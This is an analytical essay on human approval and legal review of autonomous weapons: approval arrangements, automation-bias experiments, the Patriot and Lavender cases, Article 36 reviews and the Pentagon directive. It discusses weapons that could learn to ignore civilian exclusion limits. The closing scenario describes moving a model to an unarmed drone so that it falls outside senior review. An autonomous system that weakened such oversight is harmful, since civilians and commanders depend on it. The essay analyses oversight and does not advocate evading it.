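The treaty does not specify to whom this must become apparent. A pilot who sees the bus can turn away. If an autonomous weapon has no radio link, its commander may learn about the bus only after the strike. It would be perverse if commanders could escape the duty by choosing a weapon that sends no reports. Sari insists that planners remain bound by duties that arise after activation, so they need to give the weapon a way to detect such changes or keep it out of places where such changes are likely.

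The Harpy already cancels an attack automatically when the target radar stops transmitting. Cancelling because a bus comes near the target is harder, since the weapon has to keep scanning the surroundings while it homes in. It also needs somewhere safe to crash if it can no longer climb away. But unlike a falling bomb, a loitering weapon that detects the bus early enough can circle until the road is clear.

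Article 57(3) requires a commander choosing between similar targets to strike the one where the attack is expected to harm civilians least. This is simple to apply when the commander knows about all the targets. A commander with one weapon left and two identical launchers to target, one in the field and one beside the flats, must strike the one in the field.

A weapon that attacks the first match might hit the launcher beside the flats without detecting the other launcher. Sari thinks the duty may apply when people program a weapon to choose between targets, and that they cannot fully meet that duty before the weapon has ranked the targets it finds. The ranking therefore has to include danger to civilians as well as how closely each target matches. A commander who uses a cruder weapon should still have the duty, because the commander chose that weapon.

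The duty does not settle every case. If the launcher beside the flats is loaded and the one in the field is empty, the advantages of striking them are not similar, and the commander has to decide by proportionality. If the commander needs to destroy both, striking the one in the field first gives the other time to move away from the flats. When several weapons search separately, each may find only one launcher, and nobody can compare the targets unless the weapons share what they find with each other or with headquarters.

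## Choosing who approves, and when

When weapons send what they find to headquarters, people there can compare targets. Somebody still has to decide who approves a strike, and whether it goes ahead if nobody answers. Armed forces often promise a "human in the loop", but DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase sets no minimum standard for the person's involvement. DiNapoli adds that the label depends on which process one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the process includes steering the car, but only supervises if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead.

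It is more informative to ask what the approver sees, what silence means and what happens when the radio link fails.

### Four ways to arrange approval

Suppose several loitering weapons are searching a valley and match 12 vehicles to the profile of a rocket launcher. The table compares four ways of handling those matches.

| Arrangement | What the approver sees | What silence means | If the link fails | Where it suits |
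|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | One vehicle and its surroundings | No strike | No strike | Parked or continuously tracked targets, especially near civilians |
| Batch approval | A list with a short entry for each vehicle | No strike | No new approvals, but weapons may attack vehicles already on an approved list | Fixed targets that staff have already examined |
| Veto window | A proposed strike and a countdown | The strike goes ahead | Depends on the design | Incoming missiles and shells |
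| Pre-authorisation with referral | The limits before launch, then only the doubtful cases | Weapons attack clear matches and spare doubtful ones | The same, until the time limit | Places with few civilian look-alikes and unreliable communications |

Under **per-target approval**, a weapon sends the operator its view of the first vehicle and waits. The operator checks what the vehicle is and who is near it, approves or rejects the strike, and moves on to the next vehicle. At six minutes each, as in the earlier queueing example, the operator makes the twelfth decision after 72 minutes. Some launchers will have left by then, but the weapon won't attack a vehicle just because the operator is busy. An approval should lapse if the vehicle moves or the weapon loses sight of it, since the operator approved a strike on that vehicle in that place.

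Under **batch approval**, an officer receives all 12 vehicles on one list and signs once. This saves time on questions that have the same answer for every vehicle, such as whether the rules of engagement allow attacks on launchers, but not on who is standing beside each one. If every entry has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a list of 12 contains at least one mistake 46 percent of the time. If one entry is wrong, an officer who opens only four of the 12 files will miss it two times out of three. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the same concern about fighter pilots who supervise armed drones, because a rushed pilot could overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly listed as a threat. The information on the list also becomes older as the strikes proceed.

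With a **veto window**, a weapon announces a strike and carries it out unless a supervisor intervenes. If 12 weapons announce strikes at once and one supervisor has 30 seconds to review them, that leaves 2.5 seconds for each. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to judge a vehicle can examine three, and the other nine strikes go ahead unexamined. Under per-target approval, the supervisor would still examine only three vehicles in that time, but the other nine strikes would not go ahead without approval.

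A single button that stops all 12 strikes would help a supervisor who notices something alarming, but it would also stop the valid ones. The weapons could instead announce strikes one at a time, which gives the supervisor the full 30 seconds for each and takes six minutes in all. Neither change solves a lost link. If the weapons carry on without contact, jamming turns the veto into pre-authorisation. If they stop, the enemy can end the attack by jamming. Defensive guns largely avoid this dilemma because the supervisor is usually on the same ship or base.

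Under **pre-authorisation with referral**, the commander sets limits before launch, as in the sample mission order, and the weapons refer only doubtful cases to a person. If nine of the 12 vehicles are clear matches in open ground, the operator examines the other three, which takes 18 minutes. The danger is that a weapon scores a tractor as a clear match and never refers it to the operator, so the rule for referring cases should not depend on the match score alone. It can also take into account nearby buildings, movement on the roads and the number of strikes so far.

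Hepworth and colleagues prefer "command" to "control", and their idea of command draws on mission command, the way armies delegate decisions to trusted subordinates. They find that several principles of mission command, including mutual trust and shared understanding, apply to machines only in some contexts. A lieutenant who finds the valley full of refugees knows that the commander would want to hear about it, even if the order never mentioned refugees, but a weapon would refer the question to the commander only if somebody had programmed it to refer that kind of doubt.

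### How often people follow wrong advice

Approval prevents mistakes only if the approver sometimes disagrees with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants.

The most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which simulated a drone mission. In each trial, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave a random opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

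When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people reversed their identification in 65 percent of disagreements with a machine that displayed its responses in a text box and 68 percent with a humanlike robot.

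Participants were tested from memory, so they could not look at the evidence again, and they never learned whether the robot had been right. They also had no military expertise. The experiment therefore applies most directly to an approver who sees a target briefly and cannot go back to the video. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. But recording a first judgement is evidently not enough by itself, because the participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed.

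In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. The cadets then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier aircraft, which could be classified by looking carefully, they followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for young civilians who had attended university. These estimates adjust for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

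Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The civilians also did the experiment in 2022, three years before the cadets. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Changing answers more often is sensible if that description is accurate, but in the experiment the description was the same whether the advice was right or wrong. An army that tells its officers a system has passed rigorous tests should expect them to challenge it less.

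The same researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust of AI. The number of trials used for this figure is roughly the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which suggests that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

Other research suggests that expertise helps. Of the 13 relevant studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, and evidence of bias was much weaker in the studies that gave experts realistic work. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* shows how strongly an AI may influence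 people without expertise. Nobody in one group picked out person C as a terrorist, but 35 percent did in a group that learned an AI had chosen C, and some explained that AI does not make mistakes.

The wording on an approval screen may also affect how carefully people check a target. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people showed the most distrust when software reported what it "thinks" an object is. They may have been readier to take its view at face value when it reported that it had "marked" the object. Labeling a vehicle "possible launcher" could therefore prompt more checking than labeling it "target".

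Better software does not necessarily make the approver's job easier. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

People can also distrust a machine when it is right. The American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Simply training officers to distrust machines would make this kind of mistake more likely.

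### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. A psychologist and former air-defence officer who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s says in CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British fighter as well as the US Navy jet described earlier, killing three aircrew in all. Another American fighter bombed the radar of a Patriot that had wrongly tracked it. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same campaign. The operators therefore had good reason to trust the system against missiles, but they had to use it while hundreds of friendly aircraft were also flying.

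The operators saw the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. An operator cannot tell from a missile icon that the object is really a jet. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other aircraft had atrophied. The briefing also called for a way for them to talk directly to pilots.

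After the Navy pilot's death on 2 April, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode while the war was still under way, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, later published a summary of its investigation. The board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also criticised the systems for identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's radar picture with data from other sensors.

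The last two criticisms matter at least as much as the first. If operators have a greater role but see only Patriot's own icons, they can take longer over a decision without being better able to correct it.

### The reports about Lavender

Lavender is Israeli software that searches databases for suspected combatants. In 2024, reports on the war in Gaza alleged that officers had only seconds to review its suggestions before a strike. If so, their approval could have been little more than a formality.

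Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the claim about seconds is probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They say this in a footnote and don't address the wider controversy, so it does not settle what happened, but it suggests that the fault may lie in the standard of evidence. If the rules allow a strike on weak evidence, an officer who applies them faithfully for ten minutes may approve the same wrong person as one who takes ten seconds.

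Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise warn against blaming software alone for the very high number of civilian casualties in Gaza. They list anger and vengeance, loose interpretations of the law and the presence of militants among civilians as other possible causes. They accept that such systems may have contributed by identifying targets very quickly, making mistakes or giving operators a sense of moral distance. To separate these causes, investigators would need the decision logs and the confidence thresholds in force at the time.

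### Amoroso and Tamburrini's graded framework

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the degree of human control to vary with the mission, but they say a person must always fill three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the person stops the weapon from attacking civilians when it malfunctions or misjudges a situation. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough control to bear criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, decides whether to kill.

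Their framework adapts five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | Where they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests alternatives and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Planned targets; people as targets where no civilians are present, such as on the high seas |
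| 4 | The weapon attacks unless a person stops it | Purely defensive weapons against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | The weapon attacks without further human involvement | Only under limits of place and time so tight that each targeting decision is traceable to a person |

States would write each agreed exception to levels 1 and 2 as an "if-then" rule covering what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only intercepts shells and is used in a well-ordered setting, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Loitering, swarming and machine learning are reasons for more control because they make a weapon harder to predict.

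If a loitering weapon finds an unplanned launcher, level 1 or 2 would normally apply, so it would not be enough for a person to approve the target the weapon chose.

The framework rightly treats a missile interceptor differently from a weapon that searches for vehicles, and the veto arithmetic supports confining level 4 to cases where nothing slower would work. The distinction between levels 2 and 3 is less convincing. Choosing between three suggested vehicles may make an officer think harder than answering yes or no, but it doesn't help if the software has mistaken all three for launchers. The levels also leave out some of what an approver needs. Batch approval would probably count as level 3 even if the officer spends two seconds on each entry. Pre-authorisation with referral combines level 5 for clear matches with level 3 for doubtful ones.

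### Whether somebody has to watch

Wood (2026) argues that commanders can permissibly use some weapons that nobody supervises after launch. On his account, a person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of an office without watching the heating, and a soldier who throws a grenade controls it without knowing where each fragment will go. He argues that commanders control an autonomous weapon in the same sense if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and set limits to match. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer, commanders can keep it away from building sites, or release it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

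Wood also objects that requiring direct control over each attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this objection with their level 4 exception, but stricter proposals do not.

Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending", because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, and his main example is decision-support software. The software gives its recommendation first, which influences everything the officer considers afterwards. An officer who simply defers to it is no longer making the decision, even though every strike needs the officer's approval. So a commander who planned a search carefully and then lost contact with the weapon may have exercised more control than an officer who approved every strike.

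The experiments give this warning some support. But Wood compares a careful commander with a careless approver, and the roles could easily be reversed, with the commander accepting a search area that software proposed and the approver asking for another camera angle. Wood also counts negligent use as control, since he holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun. This view of control helps establish who is responsible if the weapon kills a farmer, but not whether somebody should have looked at the target before the weapon attacked. Wood accepts that other legal and ethical rules may still forbid a particular use.

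Shany and Shereshevsky reach the opposite conclusion, even assuming that autonomous weapons obey the law better than people do. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so soldiers may hold their fire. One of their examples is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and could lawfully have shot an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers, but chose not to. If a weapon attacks every lawful target it finds, nobody can make that choice at the last moment, and the person under attack cannot hope to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky value the freedom to choose in itself, whether a soldier acts out of compassion or on a whim.

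They accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh this objection. They also accept that it would be weaker if engineers built weapons that held fire as people sometimes do, but see few signs that states plan to build them. They do not apply the objection to decision-support systems, because an officer who defers to a recommendation can still refuse it, and they consider a formal ability to refuse enough, even under heavy pressure.

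This is a serious argument for involving a person when the target is a group of soldiers, but it has little bearing on an incoming missile, which has nobody aboard. Its weakness is that it sets a low standard for human involvement, since even a supervisor with 2.5 seconds for each strike can formally refuse. Orwell held his fire partly because he could see the trousers. An officer who sees only a box marked "launcher" will not notice that the crew are washing in a stream.

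If approval is to leave room for mercy, the approver needs time and a view of the people the strike could hit. To catch mistakes, the approver needs evidence that could show the weapon has misidentified its target. An armed force can measure how well its officers catch these mistakes.

### Testing the approver

The simplest measure of how carefully an officer reviews strikes is the time taken for each decision. An officer who approves a strike in four seconds has not asked for a second camera angle. A long decision is weaker evidence of care, because the officer may have been waiting for a telephone call. Comparing easy and hard cases is more informative. If an officer spends eight seconds each on a launcher in empty desert and one beside a school, the officer is probably not examining either closely.

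The rejection rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommended targets are wrong. One officer rejects those five, while another rejects five real launchers and approves all the wrong targets. Both have a rejection rate of 5 percent. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because an officer who approves everything without looking will be right 95 percent of the time.

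Staff can answer this directly by planting wrong targets among the recommendations, as suggested earlier for the DASH experiments. They should include several kinds of error, such as a harvester labelled as a launcher, a real launcher with a family beside it and an out-of-date image. They should also count how many valid targets the officer rejects, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The test is safest in exercises with recorded sensor data. In a live operation, a separate safeguard would have to stop any strike on a planted target that the officer approved.

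If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether they usually catch more than half. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow it to about 53 to 67 percent. At a catch rate of 60 percent, officers would still approve two of the five wrong targets in every 100 recommendations.

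A realistic test takes a lot of work. If a quarter of the cases are wrong, officers will soon expect errors and look harder than they would in service. If only 2 percent are wrong, staff need 2,500 cases to include 50 errors, which means 250 hours of decisions at six minutes each. Ten officers could share the cases, but each would see only about five errors. If an officer caught three of the five, the confidence interval for that officer's detection rate would be 23 to 88 percent, which is too wide to judge the officer's ability.

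Staff can also test whether the software causes errors by having officers record their own answer before seeing its recommendation and a final answer afterward, as in the West Point experiment. If officers correctly reject 45 of the 50 wrong targets at first but only 30 after seeing the software's label, the label has led to 15 more errors. Giving officers more time with the same screen might not prevent those errors.

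## Legal review of the weapon and legal advice on the strike

Military lawyers decide whether forces can lawfully use a weapon, and they also advise commanders on individual strikes. People often confuse the two tasks. When engineers retrain a system's software, the lawyers have to decide whether forces can still lawfully use it. Officers who have learned to catch the old version's mistakes may miss those of the new one.

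Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For advice on a strike, Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders when necessary. It does not require the adviser to agree to the strike, so the commander still decides.

| | Weapon review | Advice on a strike |
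|---|---|---|
| Question | May forces use this weapon, and with what restrictions? | May this commander strike this target now? |
| Who does it in the US Army | Lawyers at Army headquarters | A lawyer with the unit or the operations centre |
| Evidence | Design, test results, intended use, training | Sensor images, intelligence, the estimate of civilian harm |
| Time available | Normally months before use | Minutes, for a dynamic target |
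| Likely blind spot | Conditions in one particular valley | Hidden faults in the software |

Even if a reviewer correctly concludes that a munition is lawful, a commander may still break the law by releasing it over a road full of harvesters. A legal adviser in the operations centre may understand everything on the drone video but have no way of knowing that last week's update made the software worse at telling launchers from crane trucks.

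Autonomous weapons shift some of the legal work from the adviser to the reviewer. Reviewers have not normally examined how a weapon's users choose targets, because the users apply the targeting rules themselves. If the weapon matches objects to a target profile without human approval, no adviser will see the match, so the reviewer has to find out how often the weapon makes wrong matches.

### What reviewers examine

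Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol, and only a handful of countries are publicly known to conduct regular reviews. The United States is not a party, but it began reviewing weapons before the Protocol existed. Two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe the US system in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Pentagon policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon. Reviewers ask whether the weapon's design causes unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, they consider restricting its use and may recommend training or rules of engagement. In the Army, the National Security Law Division conducts these reviews for the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior lawyer.

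The restrictions matter most for a weapon that recognises vehicles. A munition that confuses launchers with crane trucks is not inherently indiscriminate, because it would not make that mistake in a desert without crane trucks. A useful review therefore specifies the places and conditions in which the test results hold. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston. The model would not perform well on images of Germany or Russia, and it may assign as much confidence to its wrong answers there as to its right ones. The group wants Congress to require a "model card" listing the training data, tests, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon awards a contract. A lawyer reviewing a retrained model would need an updated card, since the old one describes the model before retraining.

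### Retraining in the field

Lawyers and engineers at a symposium in May 2025 discussed a scenario, recounted in the Lieber Institute article, in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the weapons' sensors no longer recognise them as military objectives. Engineers update the software, and the enemy changes the disguise. Forces in Ukraine are already in a similar cycle of innovation, and an army may need each update within hours.

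Under Army rules, a substantial change to a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the National Security Law Division must review the weapon again. The tyre update does not change the intended use, because the weapon still targets tanks, but it may have changed the effects. Software trained to accept more varied outlines may also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank, and only testing can establish whether it does.

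McKee and Colclough call the centralised process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up. They would let a unit's own lawyer do the first review and move final approval up the legal chain as the weapon matures. Theatre commanders and their legal staff, who are responsible for a whole region, could take over some categories of review. In one version, headquarters would approve a base system and the theatre would review later changes to it. McKee and Colclough also want a stricter definition of a substantial modification. A board within the National Security Law Division could fast-track urgent cases, using AI to help sort them.

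Approving a base system is probably the best of these ideas, because the local lawyer could then compare an update with it. For this to work, headquarters would have to set measurable limits, such as the permitted target classes, a maximum rate of false matches and a standard set of test images. The article does not specify such limits. It also doesn't give figures for how long reviews take, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from lawyers rather than testing.

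The local lawyer should also compare each update with the version that headquarters approved, not just with the previous one. If each update raises the false-match rate by a tenth, no single change looks substantial, but after ten updates the rate is about 2.6 times what headquarters accepted.

McKee and Colclough rightly ask when retraining on new enemy tactics should require a new review, but they leave the answer to the Army. The decision should depend more on whether the update changes what the weapon will attack or how often it will be wrong than on how much code it alters. An engineer who lowers the required match score from 95 to 80 changes one number, but may endanger more civilians than a colleague who rewrites the entire navigation software.

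### The Pentagon's senior review

An American autonomous weapon usually needs senior policy approval as well as a legal review. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. They check, among other things, that lawyers have completed their review and that the weapon can stay within limits of time and place.

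A modified weapon falls outside its earlier approval and needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the approved version. The tyre update involves the algorithm and the countermeasures. The table applies the Army and Pentagon tests to some changes in an approved weapon that targets tracked launchers.

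| Change | New Army legal review? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer map display | Probably not | No |
| Retraining on the same launcher in a new disguise | If tests show substantially different effects | Possibly, depending on the earlier approval |
| Adding a wheeled launcher | Probably | Probably, unless the earlier approval allowed new types |
| Moving from desert to farmland with the same software | Not as a modification, but existing restrictions may rule it out | Possibly, because the environment has changed |

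The wording of the first approval largely determines which target types engineers can add without a new decision from officials. If officials approved a weapon against "military vehicles", engineers could add many types, but if they approved it against two named launchers, a third would need a new decision. Broad wording saves time but means that senior officials have approved matches nobody had tested.

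The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, though not from legal review. The exempt weapons include purely semi-autonomous ones and supervised defences against incoming attacks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a particular model does not qualify as semi-autonomous, because the directive does not treat a model of tank as a "specific target group".

Before a weapon is fielded, engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and later changes must be suitably tested. The directive has no faster senior review for such changes, but the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the separate paragraph that requires a legal review, so that duty remains as the directive is worded.

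The Pentagon must tell Congress about a waiver within 30 days, under the U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out in *The NDAA* (2026), the Pentagon does not have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

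The Lieber Institute proposals would therefore remove only part of the delay. Even if the Army delegated its own legal reviews, an autonomous weapon with a new target set might still need approval from three officials in Washington. The directive may change, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August.

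### Weapons that keep learning after fielding

Retraining a weapon produces a new version that a lawyer can examine before anyone uses it. A weapon that keeps learning during operations may never have a fixed version to examine. Monthly reviews would not be enough by themselves, because the weapon could attack based on something it learned the day after the last review.

Each review would have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could plausibly learn before the next review. That is feasible only if engineers restrict what it can learn. A weapon might learn to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, which improves its shooting without changing what it shoots at. It should not be able to learn that it destroys more launchers if it ignores the exclusion distance around buildings. Learning to spare more civilian vehicles is legally safer than learning to accept weaker target matches,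 although a weapon that becomes too cautious may fail its mission.

Each weapon that learns in flight also learns from different data. A unit that launches 50 of them may have 50 different target profiles by the end of the week, and a lawyer who tests one learns little about the other 49. It would be simpler to switch off learning in flight, collect the recordings, retrain one model at the base and test it before loading it onto every weapon. The weapons would adapt more slowly, perhaps overnight instead of within minutes, but the lawyer would know which software they were running.

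### Whether a local reviewer can be independent

A theatre lawyer who reviews an update works for the headquarters that wants to use it. The Lieber Institute article proposes delegating some reviews to theatre commanders as well as their legal staff, so the officer who needs the weapon might also control its approval. McKee is the senior lawyer for the US Army in Europe and Africa, the kind of theatre command that would gain this power. He therefore knows the practical problem well, but he also has an institutional interest in the proposal.

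Central review has weaknesses too. Headquarters belongs to the same department, which wants new weapons in service. Its lawyers may never have seen the valley, whereas a local lawyer can find out that farmers there use old army lorries. The Army can keep that local knowledge without letting one office do everything. Testers outside the commander's staff could run the tests, and the theatre lawyer could decide on the results. Headquarters would receive every decision immediately and could suspend any of them. It could also recheck some at random. Rechecking one in five would give it a 67 percent chance of examining at least one of five bad approvals. Local approvals should expire after a few weeks unless headquarters confirms them.

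The lawyer advising on a strike should preferably not be the one who approved the update. Otherwise, when a match looks odd, that lawyer has to question their own earlier decision.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its existing review process. An early Pentagon statement, quoted by Breaking Defense, implied that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Later statements were vaguer, and in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, covered a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the law on weapons, so the finding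 does not show that any legal review was missing. But it is a reason not to assume that a local office will follow a procedure just because it is written down.

Independent testers may also become scarcer. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), while a Senate committee's draft would give that office more work. The draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. A lawyer reviewing an update could learn much from those records, especially about mistakes that units in other theatres had already seen.

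### Getting legal advice on a strike

Article 82 lets armed forces decide where to place legal advisers and when staff must consult them. Those choices can affect how quickly a legal question is answered.

| Arrangement | What the lawyer knows | Added delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer in the targeting cell | The case from its beginning | Little, unless the lawyer objects | One person cannot follow many targets |
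| Lawyer on call | What staff report | The call and the briefing | Staff may leave out the doubtful fact |
| Target class cleared in advance | The type of target | None | Nobody has considered the surroundings |
| Rules encoded in software | What its drafters anticipated | Almost none | One drafting error affects every strike |

A lawyer in the cell hears the analysts disagree, but a lawyer advising by telephone may not. Before the Uruzgan strike of 2010, the drone crew did not pass on the analysts' reports of children, so a lawyer relying on the crew's briefing would have received the same incomplete account. But a lawyer who has spent twelve hours with the team following a launcher may come to share the team's assumptions.

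Consulting an on-call legal adviser delays the cases waiting in the queue as well as the one under discussion. Suppose every third case in the earlier queueing example needs a four-minute call, during which the approval cell can do nothing else. The average handling time rises from 6 minutes to 7 minutes 20 seconds. At four targets an hour, the share of decisions that take longer than 15 minutes rises from 22 to about 35 percent. One lawyer can still serve several quiet headquarters this way, so the arrangement is reasonable where few targets appear or most will stay put.

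Staff can avoid some calls to a lawyer during the operation if the lawyer clears target classes beforehand. The lawyer might confirm that rocket launchers are military objectives and list the circumstances in which staff must still call, such as when a building is within 200 metres. Staff may wrongly assume that clearing a class also clears every strike on targets in that class.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose registering AI systems, tying each to an identified person or organisation, and attaching legal instruments that software checks whenever the system acts. Their definition of an AI agent includes autonomous weapons. They want to establish under whose authority a system acts, because technical permission alone does not settle this. A commander could also revoke that authority.

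This method works better for fixed limits, such as the box and the time in the sample mission order, than for rules that need interpretation, such as proportionality. It also requires someone to keep the no-strike list up to date.

Encoded rules are safer as grounds for refusing a strike than for approving one. Software can stop an attack on a launcher outside the permitted area without any other information, but if the launcher is inside the area, most of the legal questions remain. Where the rules run on the weapon itself, editing them modifies the weapon, so an officer who shortens an exclusion distance may make another weapon review necessary.

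Legal advice goes faster if lawyers separate the questions they can answer beforehand from those that need a view of the scene.

| Question | What lawyers can settle early | What depends on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Is this type of object a military objective? | Yes, for launchers and tanks | How the enemy is using a pickup or a school |
| May forces use this weapon? | The result of its review and any restrictions | Whether today's conditions fit the restrictions |
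| Is this object of the approved type? | The evidence staff will need | Whether they have that evidence |
| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | Limits for the worst case | Who is nearby and what the strike would achieve |
| Are the crew surrendering? | What staff must do if they are | Whether it is happening |

Preparation cannot fill in the right-hand column, but it leaves the lawyer more time for it.

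### A model retrained on Monday for use on Wednesday

In the invented river crossing, the brigade's autonomous weapons are approved for attacks on two named models of tracked rocket launcher. On Monday morning, intelligence staff discover that the enemy has brought in a third model, mounted on a type of lorry that local civilians also drive. Engineers retrain the software by noon, and the commander wants to use it at dawn on Wednesday.

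A lawyer can confirm on Monday afternoon that the rocket launcher is a military objective, since that does not depend on whether it has tracks or wheels. It is harder to establish whether the software can distinguish the launcher from the civilian lorry. By evening the engineers have tested the model on 300 different civilian lorries with no false matches, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent (the one-sided 95 percent upper confidence limit). At that rate, if 400 such lorries use the valley, the weapon could mistake four of them for launchers in one sweep.

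To bring that limit down to 0.1 percent, the engineers must test the software without an error on about 3,000 different lorries, rather than 3,000 frames of the same one. At one minute per picture, five analysts can label the images in ten hours, so the test could be ready on Tuesday if old drone footage shows enough different lorries. The engineers must also retest the two tracked launchers, since retraining may have changed how the software recognises them.

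Even if the tests go well, the new type probably requires a new Army legal review, because it exposes civilian lorries to a risk that the first review did not consider. Under the base-system arrangement, a theatre lawyer might finish that review on Tuesday evening and attach restrictions, such as keeping the weapon off the main road and allowing only one strike before an inspection. But the earlier senior approval covered only two named tracked launchers, so three officials must approve the changed weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive sets no deadline for their answers, so without a waiver the commander should not expect to release the weapon on Wednesday.

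Putting an operator in charge of the weapon's target selection would not exempt it from senior review, because the exemption covers only purely semi-autonomous weapons and this one also has an autonomous mode. The brigade could instead run the retrained model on an unarmed surveillance drone, because the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. The drone would point out possible launchers, and an officer would decide whether to strike them with a weapon that has already passed its reviews.

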